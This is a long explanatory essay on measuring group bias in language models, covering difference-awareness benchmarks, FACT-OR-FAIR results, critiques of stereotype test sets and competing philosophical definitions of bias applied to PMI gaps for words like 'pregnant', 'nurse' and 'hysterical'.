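Each test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the correct answer is one of two groups, and in the other half, the correct answer is that the groups should be treated alike. Many questions are rewordings of the same scenario. The legal test, for example, has only 66 scenarios in each half.

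One descriptive question is whether White workers, Black workers or neither were over-represented among US social and human service assistants in 2020. According to labour statistics, the answer is Black workers. When the choice is between White and Asian workers, the answer is neither. For the normative test N2, Wang and colleagues give the example "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women". This statement implies that women are less qualified, and they regard it as more harmful than the same statement about men. Their answer rests on the value judgement that an offensive statement does more harm if it reinforces an existing stereotype about a marginalised group.

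Suppose a model gives these answers on one test:

| Correct answer | Names the right group | Names a wrong group | Treats the groups alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of the groups | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| Treat them alike | – | 200 | 800 |

DiffAware, short for difference awareness, is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly:

$$\mathrm{DiffAware}=\frac{600}{600+100+300}=0.6$$

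CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model differentiates between groups that it should treat alike:

$$\mathrm{CtxtAware}=\frac{600}{600+200}=0.75$$

Both scores are necessary. A model that named a group in every answer, and chose the correct group whenever there was one, would have a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5. A cautious model that correctly identified ten real differences and treated the groups alike in every other question would have a CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of 0.01. Random guessing would score one third on both.

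Stanford HAI explains a score of 0.75 as meaning that a model treats groups the same in 25% of the cases where it shouldn't. For DiffAware, 25% is the maximum, because the model may have named the wrong group in some of those cases instead.

### Results, and prompts that make facts worse

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on existing benchmarks, scoring 0.95 or higher, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Models with more general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Greater capability therefore seemed to help models avoid inappropriate distinctions but not find appropriate ones.

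They then added other researchers' prompts for reducing bias, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". These lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. The exception was the asylum test, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant one group a claim to asylum instead of denying it to both. The drop was larger on normative questions, but the prompts also made factual answers less accurate. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

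Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised DiffAware on the normative tests. They generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also differentiated where they should not, and no single instruction told them when a difference mattered.

More recent models do well on some of the tests, as Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, show. They put each question in 22 forms, varying the layout of the answer choices and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. The table gives the lowest and highest DiffAware across these forms:

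| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D1, religion | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| D2, occupation | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| D3, law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| N1, harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| N3, help to enter an occupation | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |

Both models answer most of the factual questions about occupations correctly. They do worse than random guessing on the religion questions, and DiffAware doesn't show whether they choose the wrong country or call the two equal.

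Across repeated runs of one model on one test, the form of the question typically explained about 90% of the variation in DiffAware. This percentage doesn't measure differences between models, and the variation it describes can be small. GPT-5.5's score on occupations varied by only 5 points, but Claude's varied by 25, so a ranking of similar models based on one form of the question is unreliable.

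### Facts about groups and judgements about individuals

A model might know a statistic and then apply it too readily to a person. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests both the knowledge and how models apply it, using 19 US statistics on topics including poverty, crime and life expectancy. Its objective queries ask which group has the highest or lowest rate. Its subjective queries describe four people by name, age, gender and race and ask for a judgement, such as who is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting. The researchers expect a fair model to choose at random over many trials.

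Some subjective queries contain extra text designed to trigger errors known from psychology. Prompts that test for representativeness, the tendency to judge a person by how well they fit a picture of their group, first name the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Prompts that test for attribution error describe a news report about one member of a group, and those that test for in-group bias assign the model a race and gender.

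The researchers tested six language models and four image generators. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Facts, gender | Facts, race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 55 | 98 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 97 | 47 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 40 | 98 | 96 |
| DALL-E 3 (images) | 58 | 30 | 96 | 85 |
| Midjourney (images) | 49 | 25 | 99 | 76 |

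Guessing would give 50% on facts about gender and 25% on facts about race, so Midjourney did no better than chance. Each language model gave only 90 answers about gender, and the scores of GPT-4o and Llama differ by a single answer.

The fairness score is high if a model spreads its answers evenly between groups, but also if it gives the same answers whether the question asks for the highest or the lowest rate. A model that answered "male" to every question would therefore get a perfect score.

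When the prompt stated which sex had the higher rate, the language models chose someone of that sex in 66% to 70% of the relevant cases, compared with 50% for a random choice. The news report had a weaker effect, at 54% to 57%. Huang and colleagues count both effects as bias. They link the first to representativeness, although psychologists usually associate that term with ignoring such statistics. But if the model has no other relevant evidence about the four people, a guess that follows the statistics is more likely to be right than a random one. The test therefore relies on the value judgment that group statistics should not count for or against an individual, and philosophers disagree about when that holds.

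Huang and colleagues also prove a trade-off between factuality and diversity. If a question has *k* possible answers and a model is right with probability *a*, the evenness of its answers (their entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1) can be at most

$$E_{\max}(a)=-\frac{a\log a+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\log k}$$

With two options, the maximum evenness score is 1 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0 at 100%. This limit applies only when accuracy and evenness are measured on the same question, so a model can still be accurate on the objective queries and even-handed on the subjective ones. On gender, GPT-4o comes close to doing both.

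### A missing ability or a shortcut?

A low DiffAware score doesn't show why a model did badly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They call this fairness heuristic substitution and compare it to the way people replace a hard question with an easier one.

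If they are right, splitting the problem into steps should help. They gave models two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one allowing inequalities that benefit the least advantaged. Each model first had to say which principle applied, "liberty" or "difference", and then answer the question. They used only the four normative tests, since a model might fail a descriptive test because it lacks knowledge. They compared this method with four others that lacked the separate first step. Across ten models, it had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

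However, many models now chose "difference" nearly every time. On N3, eight of the ten did so for more than 96% of questions, although it was right for only half. Here are the results of GPT-5.6 Luna on that test:

| | Direct question | Two steps | Two steps, correct principle supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffAware | 77% | 90% | 92% |
| CtxtAware | 58% | 51% | 82% |
| All questions answered correctly | 60% | 52% | 86% |

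The model's DiffAware score rose while its answers as a whole got worse. The model did well once the researchers told it which principle applied, so its main weakness on this test was judging when a difference matters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut had moved to the first step instead of disappearing.

On the tests of harmful assumptions and phrases, the share of correct answers rose in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, compared with 9 of 20 on N3 and N4. But in the same 18, the share was also higher than with the direct question when the researchers supplied the wrong principle. The extra step evidently helped, though not because the models had worked out which principle applied.

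Zhang and colleagues also searched seven of the models for the neurons whose activity changed most when one label was switched for the other. When the models answered directly, the neurons linked to equal treatment were more active in over 70% of scenarios in six of the seven. This fits the idea of a default, but only the label differed when they selected the neurons, so some may respond to the word "liberty" rather than to a principle of fairness.

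*DART* (2026) used further training to raise a small Llama model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also found that gains in accuracy could make the model's explanations more harmful, so it added a repair stage to counter this.

### Where the line is disputed

Wang and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their categories are not always clear. For example, one benchmark checks whether a model finds "John ran into his old football friend" more probable than the same sentence about Shaniqua. Wang and colleagues call it a correlation test because the preference may only reflect a pattern in the world, but they accept that others could call it normative.

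Even the descriptive tests involve judgement. Under the asylum test, a group counts as able to argue for asylum if a dataset gives the country the maximum rating on at least two of 36 forms of government discrimination. These forms range from failing to protect a minority against violence to restricting the public observance of holidays, and an immigration lawyer might well use a different standard.

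The normative tests, in turn, depend on facts. In N3, a group needs more help if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and the group's share of the job is less than three quarters of its share of the workforce. Anyone who agrees that affirmative action is necessary to correct past discrimination in employment can work out the answer from these figures. But the question put to the model doesn't mention that value. A model that had learned the figures but gave answers opposed to affirmative action would score as badly as one that had never learned them, so a low score may reflect disagreement with that value rather than a lack of awareness. Likewise, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a higher DiffAware partly reflects closer agreement with the values of the people who wrote the tests.

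Wang and colleagues respond that they state their values openly, and they advise users to choose the tests whose values they accept rather than average all eight. This reasonably defends the suite, but individual questions remain ambiguous. "Which phrase is more harmful?" is descriptive if it means which phrase most people would call more harmful, because a survey could answer that, but a survey isn't enough if it means which phrase people ought to object to more.

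## Which associations should count as bias

A survey can establish which associations people object to, and official figures can establish which are accurate, but deciding which count as bias also requires a definition of the word. Researchers and philosophers have defined it in at least four ways: as any difference between groups, a departure from the facts, a harm that someone can state, or a departure from a norm. For example, the PMI gap for "nurse" on Wikipedia is a bias towards women if any difference counts, but a bias towards men if the workforce is the standard, because women outnumber men in nursing by more than the gap suggests.

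### Any difference between groups

The politicians study uses the broadest definition, which counts any systematic difference between groups as bias, whether or not it harms anyone. Under this definition, the association between "pregnant" and women is a bias.

The argument for this definition is that it separates measuring from judging. A researcher who leaves out harmless differences has to know beforehand which ones are harmless, and when physicians still diagnosed hysteria, "hysterical" might have been counted among them. If the researcher reports every difference, later readers can disagree about which ones are harmful.

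The neutral sense of the word is also old. In an excerpt from his book *Bias* (2022) in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly traces it to lawn bowling. In the 1500s, ball makers put lead in one side of each ball so that it would roll in a curve. Players called this the ball's bias, and it was part of the game's challenge.

Some philosophers still use the word in this way. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) sets out a "functional" account, on which a bias is an assumption that lets a mind or a program choose between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above, so people see certain shaded circles on a flat page as bumps. Nobody could learn from experience without such assumptions, and whether a particular one is good or bad is a separate question.

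This neutral sense is narrower than "any difference", though. On the functional account, a model has a bias if it uses a person's gender to fill in what the prompt leaves out. A PMI gap in a corpus is not yet a bias, because word counts alone involve no inference. Johnson imagines an admissions program, MatGPT, that rejects a woman's application to study mathematics because most of the successful students in its training data were men.

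The main objection to the broad definition is that readers hear "biased" as an accusation. A headline about a model's bias against women could rest partly on the model's association of "pregnant" with women. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, even doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that not every neutral use is a misuse. The history of the word seems to support Kelly, but researchers who only want the neutral meaning don't need to settle this, because they lose very little by using "skew" or "difference", which don't sound like accusations.

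### A departure from the facts

On the second definition, an association is bias only if it misrepresents the world. If 85% of real nurses are women, a model is unbiased when 85% of the nurses in its stories are women, and biased when all of them are. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, call this kind of deviation statistical bias, and the "deviation bias" of Wang, Brignac and colleagues is another version of it.

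Judging a model's bias against real-world statistics is attractive because people with different moral views can agree on the answer. They can compare a model's stories with a labour survey without first deciding whether more men ought to become nurses. This standard also distinguishes a model's faults from those of the society it describes. If low pay or custom keeps men out of nursing, employers and schools are at fault, and a model that wrote about equal numbers of male and female nurses would only make the problem harder to see.

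However, much of what a model writes is not a claim about the world. A thousand stories about female nurses are not false unless a reader takes them as a picture of the workforce, and a children's book about animals who run a hospital has no real workforce to compare it with. The definition also can't be applied to most trait words, because there are no official figures for them, so it works better for occupations than for the words that people find most offensive.

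Errors that come from misleading evidence pose a further difficulty. The reviewer of Kelly's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who once had good evidence that the sun went round the earth were wrong but not biased. A model could be in the same position if it learned from biographies that mention divorce mainly when the subject is a woman. It would misrepresent who gets divorced, even though it had learned correctly from its data.

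A defender can answer this by separating the process from its outcome. Public Discourse (2023), another review of Kelly's book, gives the example of a philosopher who asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his work and gets one that exaggerates its importance. The outcome is biased even though the process is not. This answer seems good enough here, since someone who computes a PMI gap is studying the descriptions, not the good faith of whoever produced them. It doesn't help with associations that are accurate but still seem to wrong people, which are the hardest cases for this definition.

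### A harm that someone can state

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers about "bias" in language technology. About a third had no apparent moral motivation and were often concerned only with how well a system performed. Another 16% gave vague reasons or none. Some papers used "racial bias" for word embeddings that place African American names close to unpleasant words, and others used it for filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The embeddings affect how a system portrays people, while the filters affect the people who write the tweets, so fixing one problem may not help with the other.

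Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Without such a statement, a paper can end up measuring something other than the harm that motivated it. They found that thirty of the papers gave the unfair distribution of jobs or other resources as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and imagined an effect on, for example, the screening of job applications.

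Such a statement is easy to write for "hysterical" but much harder for "pregnant", and the PMI gap cannot show this difference. A model that describes women in office as hysterical encourages readers to dismiss what those women say, because calling someone hysterical means treating her argument as a symptom.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) later applied the same standard to four sets of sentences used to test for stereotyping, including StereoSet and WinoBias. The title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to test for racial stereotypes and begins with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon. In samples from the four sets, the share of items with none of the problems the researchers listed ranged from 0% in one half of StereoSet to 58% in Winogender.

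Some of the stereotyped sentences in StereoSet are true. In one item, a sentence about Afghanistan's border is followed by "Most people there are Muslim". StereoSet treats a model as ideal if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence half of the time, so it penalises a model for assigning higher probabilities to true sentences of this kind. According to *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a model should arguably assign them higher probabilities.

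Another StereoSet item compares "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean". A model that gives "caring" a higher probability has not shown a harmful stereotype, because most people would say that mothers are more often caring than mean. The harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which devalues work in the home and portrays men as uninterested parents. StereoSet cannot detect that belief here because both sentences are about mothers. The PMI gap is better on this point because it keeps the trait fixed and measures whether "caring" is more common for mothers than for fathers.

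The obvious objection to defining bias by harm is that harm is difficult to prove. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) reports finding surprisingly few systematic studies of real-world harm from biased language models. Most researchers had shown only that a model could do harm. If an association counted as bias only when there was better evidence of harm, hardly any published PMI result would qualify.

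But *Language (Technology) is Power* asks for reasons, not measured consequences, and it counts a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself. This makes the standard much easier to meet, perhaps too easy, since an imaginative researcher could write a statement of harm for nearly any word, including "football". Still, stating a reason lets other people challenge it and lets researchers ask the people it concerns, as the StereoTales study did with its raters.

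Harm alone does not define bias either, because bias also requires a difference between groups. The Notre Dame reviewer recalls a player's remark that the football coach Vince Lombardi treated everyone the same, "just like dogs". If so, he treated his players badly but without bias. A model that called everyone hysterical would likewise demean people, but its PMI gap would be zero.

### A departure from a norm

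Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard of any kind, whether statistical, moral or legal, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Equal association, accuracy and avoiding harm are all such standards for a description. In the figures they cite, women are 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the general population, but whether either is morally biased depends on why one sex is underrepresented. Danks and London add that a shortage of women is more likely to reflect discrimination, given the history of the workplace, although men in speech pathology may face unfair obstacles too.

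Kelly's account is similar but stricter. According to Kishore's (2024) review of *Bias*, Kelly takes bias in the pejorative sense to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm rather than a merely conventional or statistical one. To call a nonzero PMI gap bias in this sense, one therefore has to show that equal association is a norm the text ought to meet.

The relevant norm depends on a person's role. Kelly gives the example of a judge who saw the defendant commit the crime. This person could be an unbiased witness but not an unbiased juror. Kishore objects that the judge might put the memory aside and follow the evidence in court. That is possible, but courts have good reason not to rely on it.

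Likewise, the right standard for a language model depends on the task. If a user asks who works as a nurse, the answer should match the workforce. If a user asks for a picture book about jobs, equal numbers of men and women may be the better standard. Danks and London describe how developers might deliberately train a program for allocating healthcare on data that reflect a fairer population than the real one, accepting statistical bias to avoid moral bias.

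This account explains why disputes about bias so often go unresolved. Two people can apply different standards to the same gap for "nurse" and both be right. On this account, a bare accusation of bias is also uninformative, as Danks and London say, because it leaves out the norm and the size of the departure from it.

Critics reply that departures from norms are too common to all count as bias. Someone who always mispronounces a word or makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from a standard without being biased. Kelly accepts that these examples seem to be a problem for his account, but answers that he is offering an "explication", a tidied-up concept that keeps what is theoretically important and may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The Notre Dame reviewer is not persuaded, and adds the example of a referee who always makes the same wrong call but makes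 it equally often against both teams, and so is incompetent rather than biased.

This is a fair criticism of the general theory, but it matters less for gender. The wrong calls don't seem like bias because they affect both teams equally, and Kelly says that typical cases of bias break the symmetry rule of treating like cases alike. The reviewer adds that the cases must be alike in relevant ways. People therefore have to decide whether being a woman is relevant for a given word and task. It is relevant to the risk of pregnancy but not to whether a person deserves the word "intelligent". The theory identifies this question but doesn't answer it, which is a limitation.

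Sometimes no available choice satisfies every norm. Danks and London discuss variables that carry statistical information but, morally or legally, should not. Using such a variable violates a moral or legal norm, while ignoring it makes a program's predictions less accurate. They also consider a trait that is relevant to a job and unobjectionable to use, but hard to measure and correlated with gender. They leave open whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for it.

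### When an accurate association wrongs someone

Resnik gives an everyday example of this problem. At a party of well-dressed people, it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support that assumption. It is not obvious what makes the assumption wrong.

An invented hospital makes the issue more precise. It has 300 nurses, of whom 255 (85%) are women, and 100 doctors, of whom 40 are women. A woman who works there is a nurse with a probability of 255/295, or 86%. For a man the probability is 45/105, or 43%. A visitor who has no other information can guess in two ways:

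| Rule | Doctors taken for nurses | Nurses taken for doctors | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess "nurse" for everyone | 40 women, 60 men | 0 | 100 |
| Guess "nurse" for women, "doctor" for men | 40 women | 45 men | 85 |

The visitor makes 15 more errors among 400 people by ignoring gender. In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler takes this kind of loss seriously. She discusses the Black historian John Hope Franklin, whom a white woman at his Washington club took for an attendant and asked to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men in the building were staff, her guess had some statistical support. Gendler argues that people who live in a society divided by categories they reject must either neglect information about base rates (the actual frequencies in each group) or absorb it and then work to control the associations it creates.

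Jessie Munton, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), argues that an accurate generalisation can still be flawed as knowledge. People who hold a statistical belief also have some idea, often unspoken, of the circumstances in which it would stay true. "Most nurses are women" is true of the present workforce. Someone who attributes this to women's nature will expect it to stay true under different pay, training and customs, and will probably be wrong. "Most pregnant people are women" would stay true under nearly all such changes. Two associations can therefore have the same PMI gap and be equally accurate, while one is a much worse guide to new cases. A model trained on American text makes this sort of error if it treats a doctor in Latvia, where most doctors are women, as a man by default.

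This argument is useful to anyone who defines bias as departure from the facts, because it shows a factual mistake in a belief that looks accurate. But it doesn't apply to the hospital visitor, who may understand why most nurses are women.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's argument applies better to the visitor. In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), she argues that how much evidence a person needs before accepting something depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. By this standard, a person shouldn't accept that a particular man is a janitor just because most people of his nationality at a school are janitors. When many people make the same inference, the mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same group. In the table, the visitor makes fewer errors with the second rule, but every doctor taken for a nurse is a woman. The men who are misidentified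 are nurses taken for doctors, which is flattering by the usual ranking of the two jobs.

Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019). She argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, because people care about what others think of them as well as how others treat them. In a society shaped by racism, she argues, the evidence may even favour a racist belief, so the usual explanation of what is wrong with such beliefs, that they are irrational, doesn't always work. She concludes that there must be moral norms for belief as well as norms of evidence.

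A defender of base rates can reject Basu's conclusion. The 86% probability is correct, and a visitor who refused to believe it would be fooling himself. The Notre Dame reviewer's principle that people should fit their beliefs to their evidence supports this defense. On this view, the visitor is wrong only if he treats 86% as certainty or doesn't read the doctor's badge. Base rates can also protect people. A physician who sees a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy, and ignoring her sex in the name of equal treatment would be negligent.

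The two sides agree more than they appear to. The physician's question is acceptable because a wrong guess does little harm and the patient can correct it at once, and it is also acceptable under Bolinger's test. Both Bolinger and the defender would tell the visitor to look at the badge. They still disagree about whether a private, well-calibrated guess can wrong anyone if the visitor never acts on it. That disagreement matters less for language models, because what a model writes for a reader is not private.

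### Can a model learn which regularities are acceptable?

If the acceptability of an association depends on more than its accuracy, a model trained only to predict words may have no way to learn it. Resnik makes this argument with three statements about nurses:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses often wear blue on the job.
- At a formal event, a nurse will probably be in a dress.

The association between nurses and healthcare is true by definition, while their associations with blue clothing and dresses hold only as things now stand. Using blue clothing to identify a nurse is fine, but using a dress would be unacceptable in many situations. Training rewards a model for predicting all three associations, and nothing in the text marks the one with dresses as different in kind. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is inherent in language models.

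In his view, later training on human ratings doesn't solve the problem. It adds the judgements of a few raters to the habits of an enormous number of writers, and developers keep the new model close to the old one so that it stays fluent. He cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans with positive words such as "intelligent" but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in their dialect.

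The conclusion that models have "no basis" for the distinction seems too strong. A large corpus also contains writing about norms, including many complaints about calling women hysterical, and a model can learn those word patterns too. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but says this proves little about how it represents nurses the rest of the time. The debiasing experiments partly support him. Veloso and Schütze found that stereotypes and factual gender share many neurons, but Limisiewicz and colleagues could separate the two to some extent. Resnik acknowledges that his argument is not a proof.

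He proposes starting with models that keep a word's stable meaning apart from what it conveys in context. This would protect "sister", but it wouldn't settle the other cases, because blue clothing and the dress are both outside the meaning of "nurse", and women are outside the definition of "pregnant". Someone would still have to decide which of these contingent facts a model may use.

Resnik also offers a formula for harmful bias, and it turns out to be closely related to PMI. It compares a model's output when the model has all the information in a prompt with its output when the unacceptable information, such as gender, is missing. The measure of comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The preprint defines harmful bias as the inverse of this divergence. That must be a slip, because a model that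 took no notice of gender would then have infinite harmful bias. The divergence itself fits his description. For a model that writes one word about a woman, it is

$$D=\sum_w p(w|f)\log_2\frac{p(w|f)}{p(w)}=\sum_w p(w|f)\,\mathrm{PMI}(f,w)$$

where *p(w)* is the word's probability when the prompt doesn't mention gender. This is the average PMI with women of the words the model writes about them. "Pregnant" and "hysterical" both add to it. To exclude "pregnant", a researcher has to declare gender an acceptable basis for that word, so the formula has a place for the moral judgement but can't make it.

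### People outside the two groups

All these examples divide people into women and men. Calado (2025) argues in *Some Myths About Bias* that researchers who think in such pairs also tend to treat bias as either present or absent, and to assume that fairness means symmetry between the two sides. One well-known debiasing method, for example, moves the word "babysit" until it is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". Calado objects that the strength of an association doesn't indicate whether it is harmful, or what kind of harm it does. A researcher who assumes that all bias is harmful will treat the link between femininity and motherhood as demeaning without asking whether it is.

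She is right about the measures, though most of this criticism would still apply if researchers used ten gender categories. A separate problem with the gap between two groups is that descriptions of anyone else do not affect it. If the model in the invented example also writes 200 descriptions of non-binary people, the PMI gap for "pregnant" will be 5.17 bits whether the word appears in all 200 or in none.

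This matters especially for "pregnant", because researchers often use it as an example of a harmless fact. Some men and some non-binary people are pregnant. A hospital system that has learned to follow "pregnant" with "she" will write the wrong pronoun in a pregnant man's letter, even if the association is accurate in general. He is in the same position as the female doctor in the corridor. *Language (Technology) is Power* mentions a study of systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The study found that systems built on a strict division into two genders reproduce popular ideas about gender and help maintain them.

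Reporting a separate PMI for each group would make the omission visible, but small groups produce unstable scores, as the 66 non-binary politicians did. For such groups, reading the descriptions may be more informative than scoring them.

### Four pairs of words

The definitions give different verdicts on four familiar associations. The norm-based definition has two rows because its verdict depends on the task.

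| Bias as | Woman and pregnant | Woman and nurse | Woman and hysterical | Man and intelligent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Departure from the facts | Only if it differs from the real rates | Only if it differs from the workforce | No agreed facts to compare | Yes, if the sexes are equally intelligent |
| Stated harm | Rarely, but yes if a pregnant man becomes "she" | Yes, if it narrows people's choices or belittles female doctors | Yes, it helps readers dismiss women | Yes, it casts doubt on women's ability |
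| Departure from a norm, in a summary of who does or is what | No | No, if it matches the workforce | Yes | Yes |
| Departure from a norm, in a description based only on a name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Definitions of bias differ most on the word "nurse". A person can consistently think that most nurses in a model's text are women, that this is accurate, that it discourages some boys from nursing, and that it would be fine in a report on the workforce. These opinions support different answers to whether the model is biased.

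Associating "hysterical" with women counts as bias under every definition except the factual one, which many people would consider the most objective. The factual definition doesn't settle the case because "hysterical" expresses a judgement about whether someone's feelings are excessive, and two honest observers of the same outburst may disagree. Defenders of the definition could say that women are not in fact more hysterical than men, so any gap is an error, but that claim depends on the same judgement.

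"Intelligent" is different because it is a compliment. No single description is insulting, and any harm to women comes from the descriptions that lack the word. A reader who sees one text at a time can't notice this possible harm, but a comparison of rates can reveal it.

If the norm is that a description should rest on evidence about the person, "pregnant" violates it just as "fragile" does, although the last row may seem too severe on this word. A model given only a blank and a female politician's name has no evidence that she is pregnant. Biology explains why the word is more common near women's names, but it doesn't justify applying the word to a particular woman.

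### What each definition asks of a PMI report

In the politicians study, "pregnant" has a PMI gap of 3.9 and "fragile" has a gap of 3.7. How a researcher should describe these gaps depends on the definition of bias.

If any difference counts as bias, the researcher should report both words as biases of similar size, give the uncertainty of each gap and keep words that look harmless. The researcher must also warn readers that "bias" does not imply harm here, and say which groups were compared and which were left out.

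A researcher who defines bias as a departure from the facts needs outside figures for the people the texts describe. The models produced "pregnant" 49 times as often beside women's names as beside men's, but few if any of the male politicians can have been pregnant, so the real ratio is probably far higher. By this definition, the models associate the word with women too weakly. There are no figures for "fragile", so the researcher cannot tell whether that association is biased.

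Under the definition based on harm, the researcher must explain in a sentence or two how each word could do harm. For "fragile", the researcher might write that the word presents women as unfit for the strain of office and so may lose them votes. The gap is not evidence for this claim about voters, but stating the claim lets readers see what evidence would support it. The researcher should also read a sample of the texts, because a word like "fragile" may describe a coalition or a ceasefire instead of a person. If the researcher can't think of a plausible harm, as with "pregnant" in most settings, the word should appear in the table of results without being labeled as bias.

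A researcher who defines bias by a norm has to name the task and the standard, and should do so before looking at the list of words. Otherwise the researcher can too easily apply parity to the words they dislike and accuracy to the rest. If a system summarises what newspapers have written about politicians, the standard could be fidelity to those newspapers, and a gap of 3.7 for "fragile" might be correct. If a system introduces a candidate to voters, the standard could be that every adjective needs support in the candidate's record. The researcher would then have to check the adjectives against those records, because a system could have a gap of zero and still call women and men "fragile" without support at the same rate.
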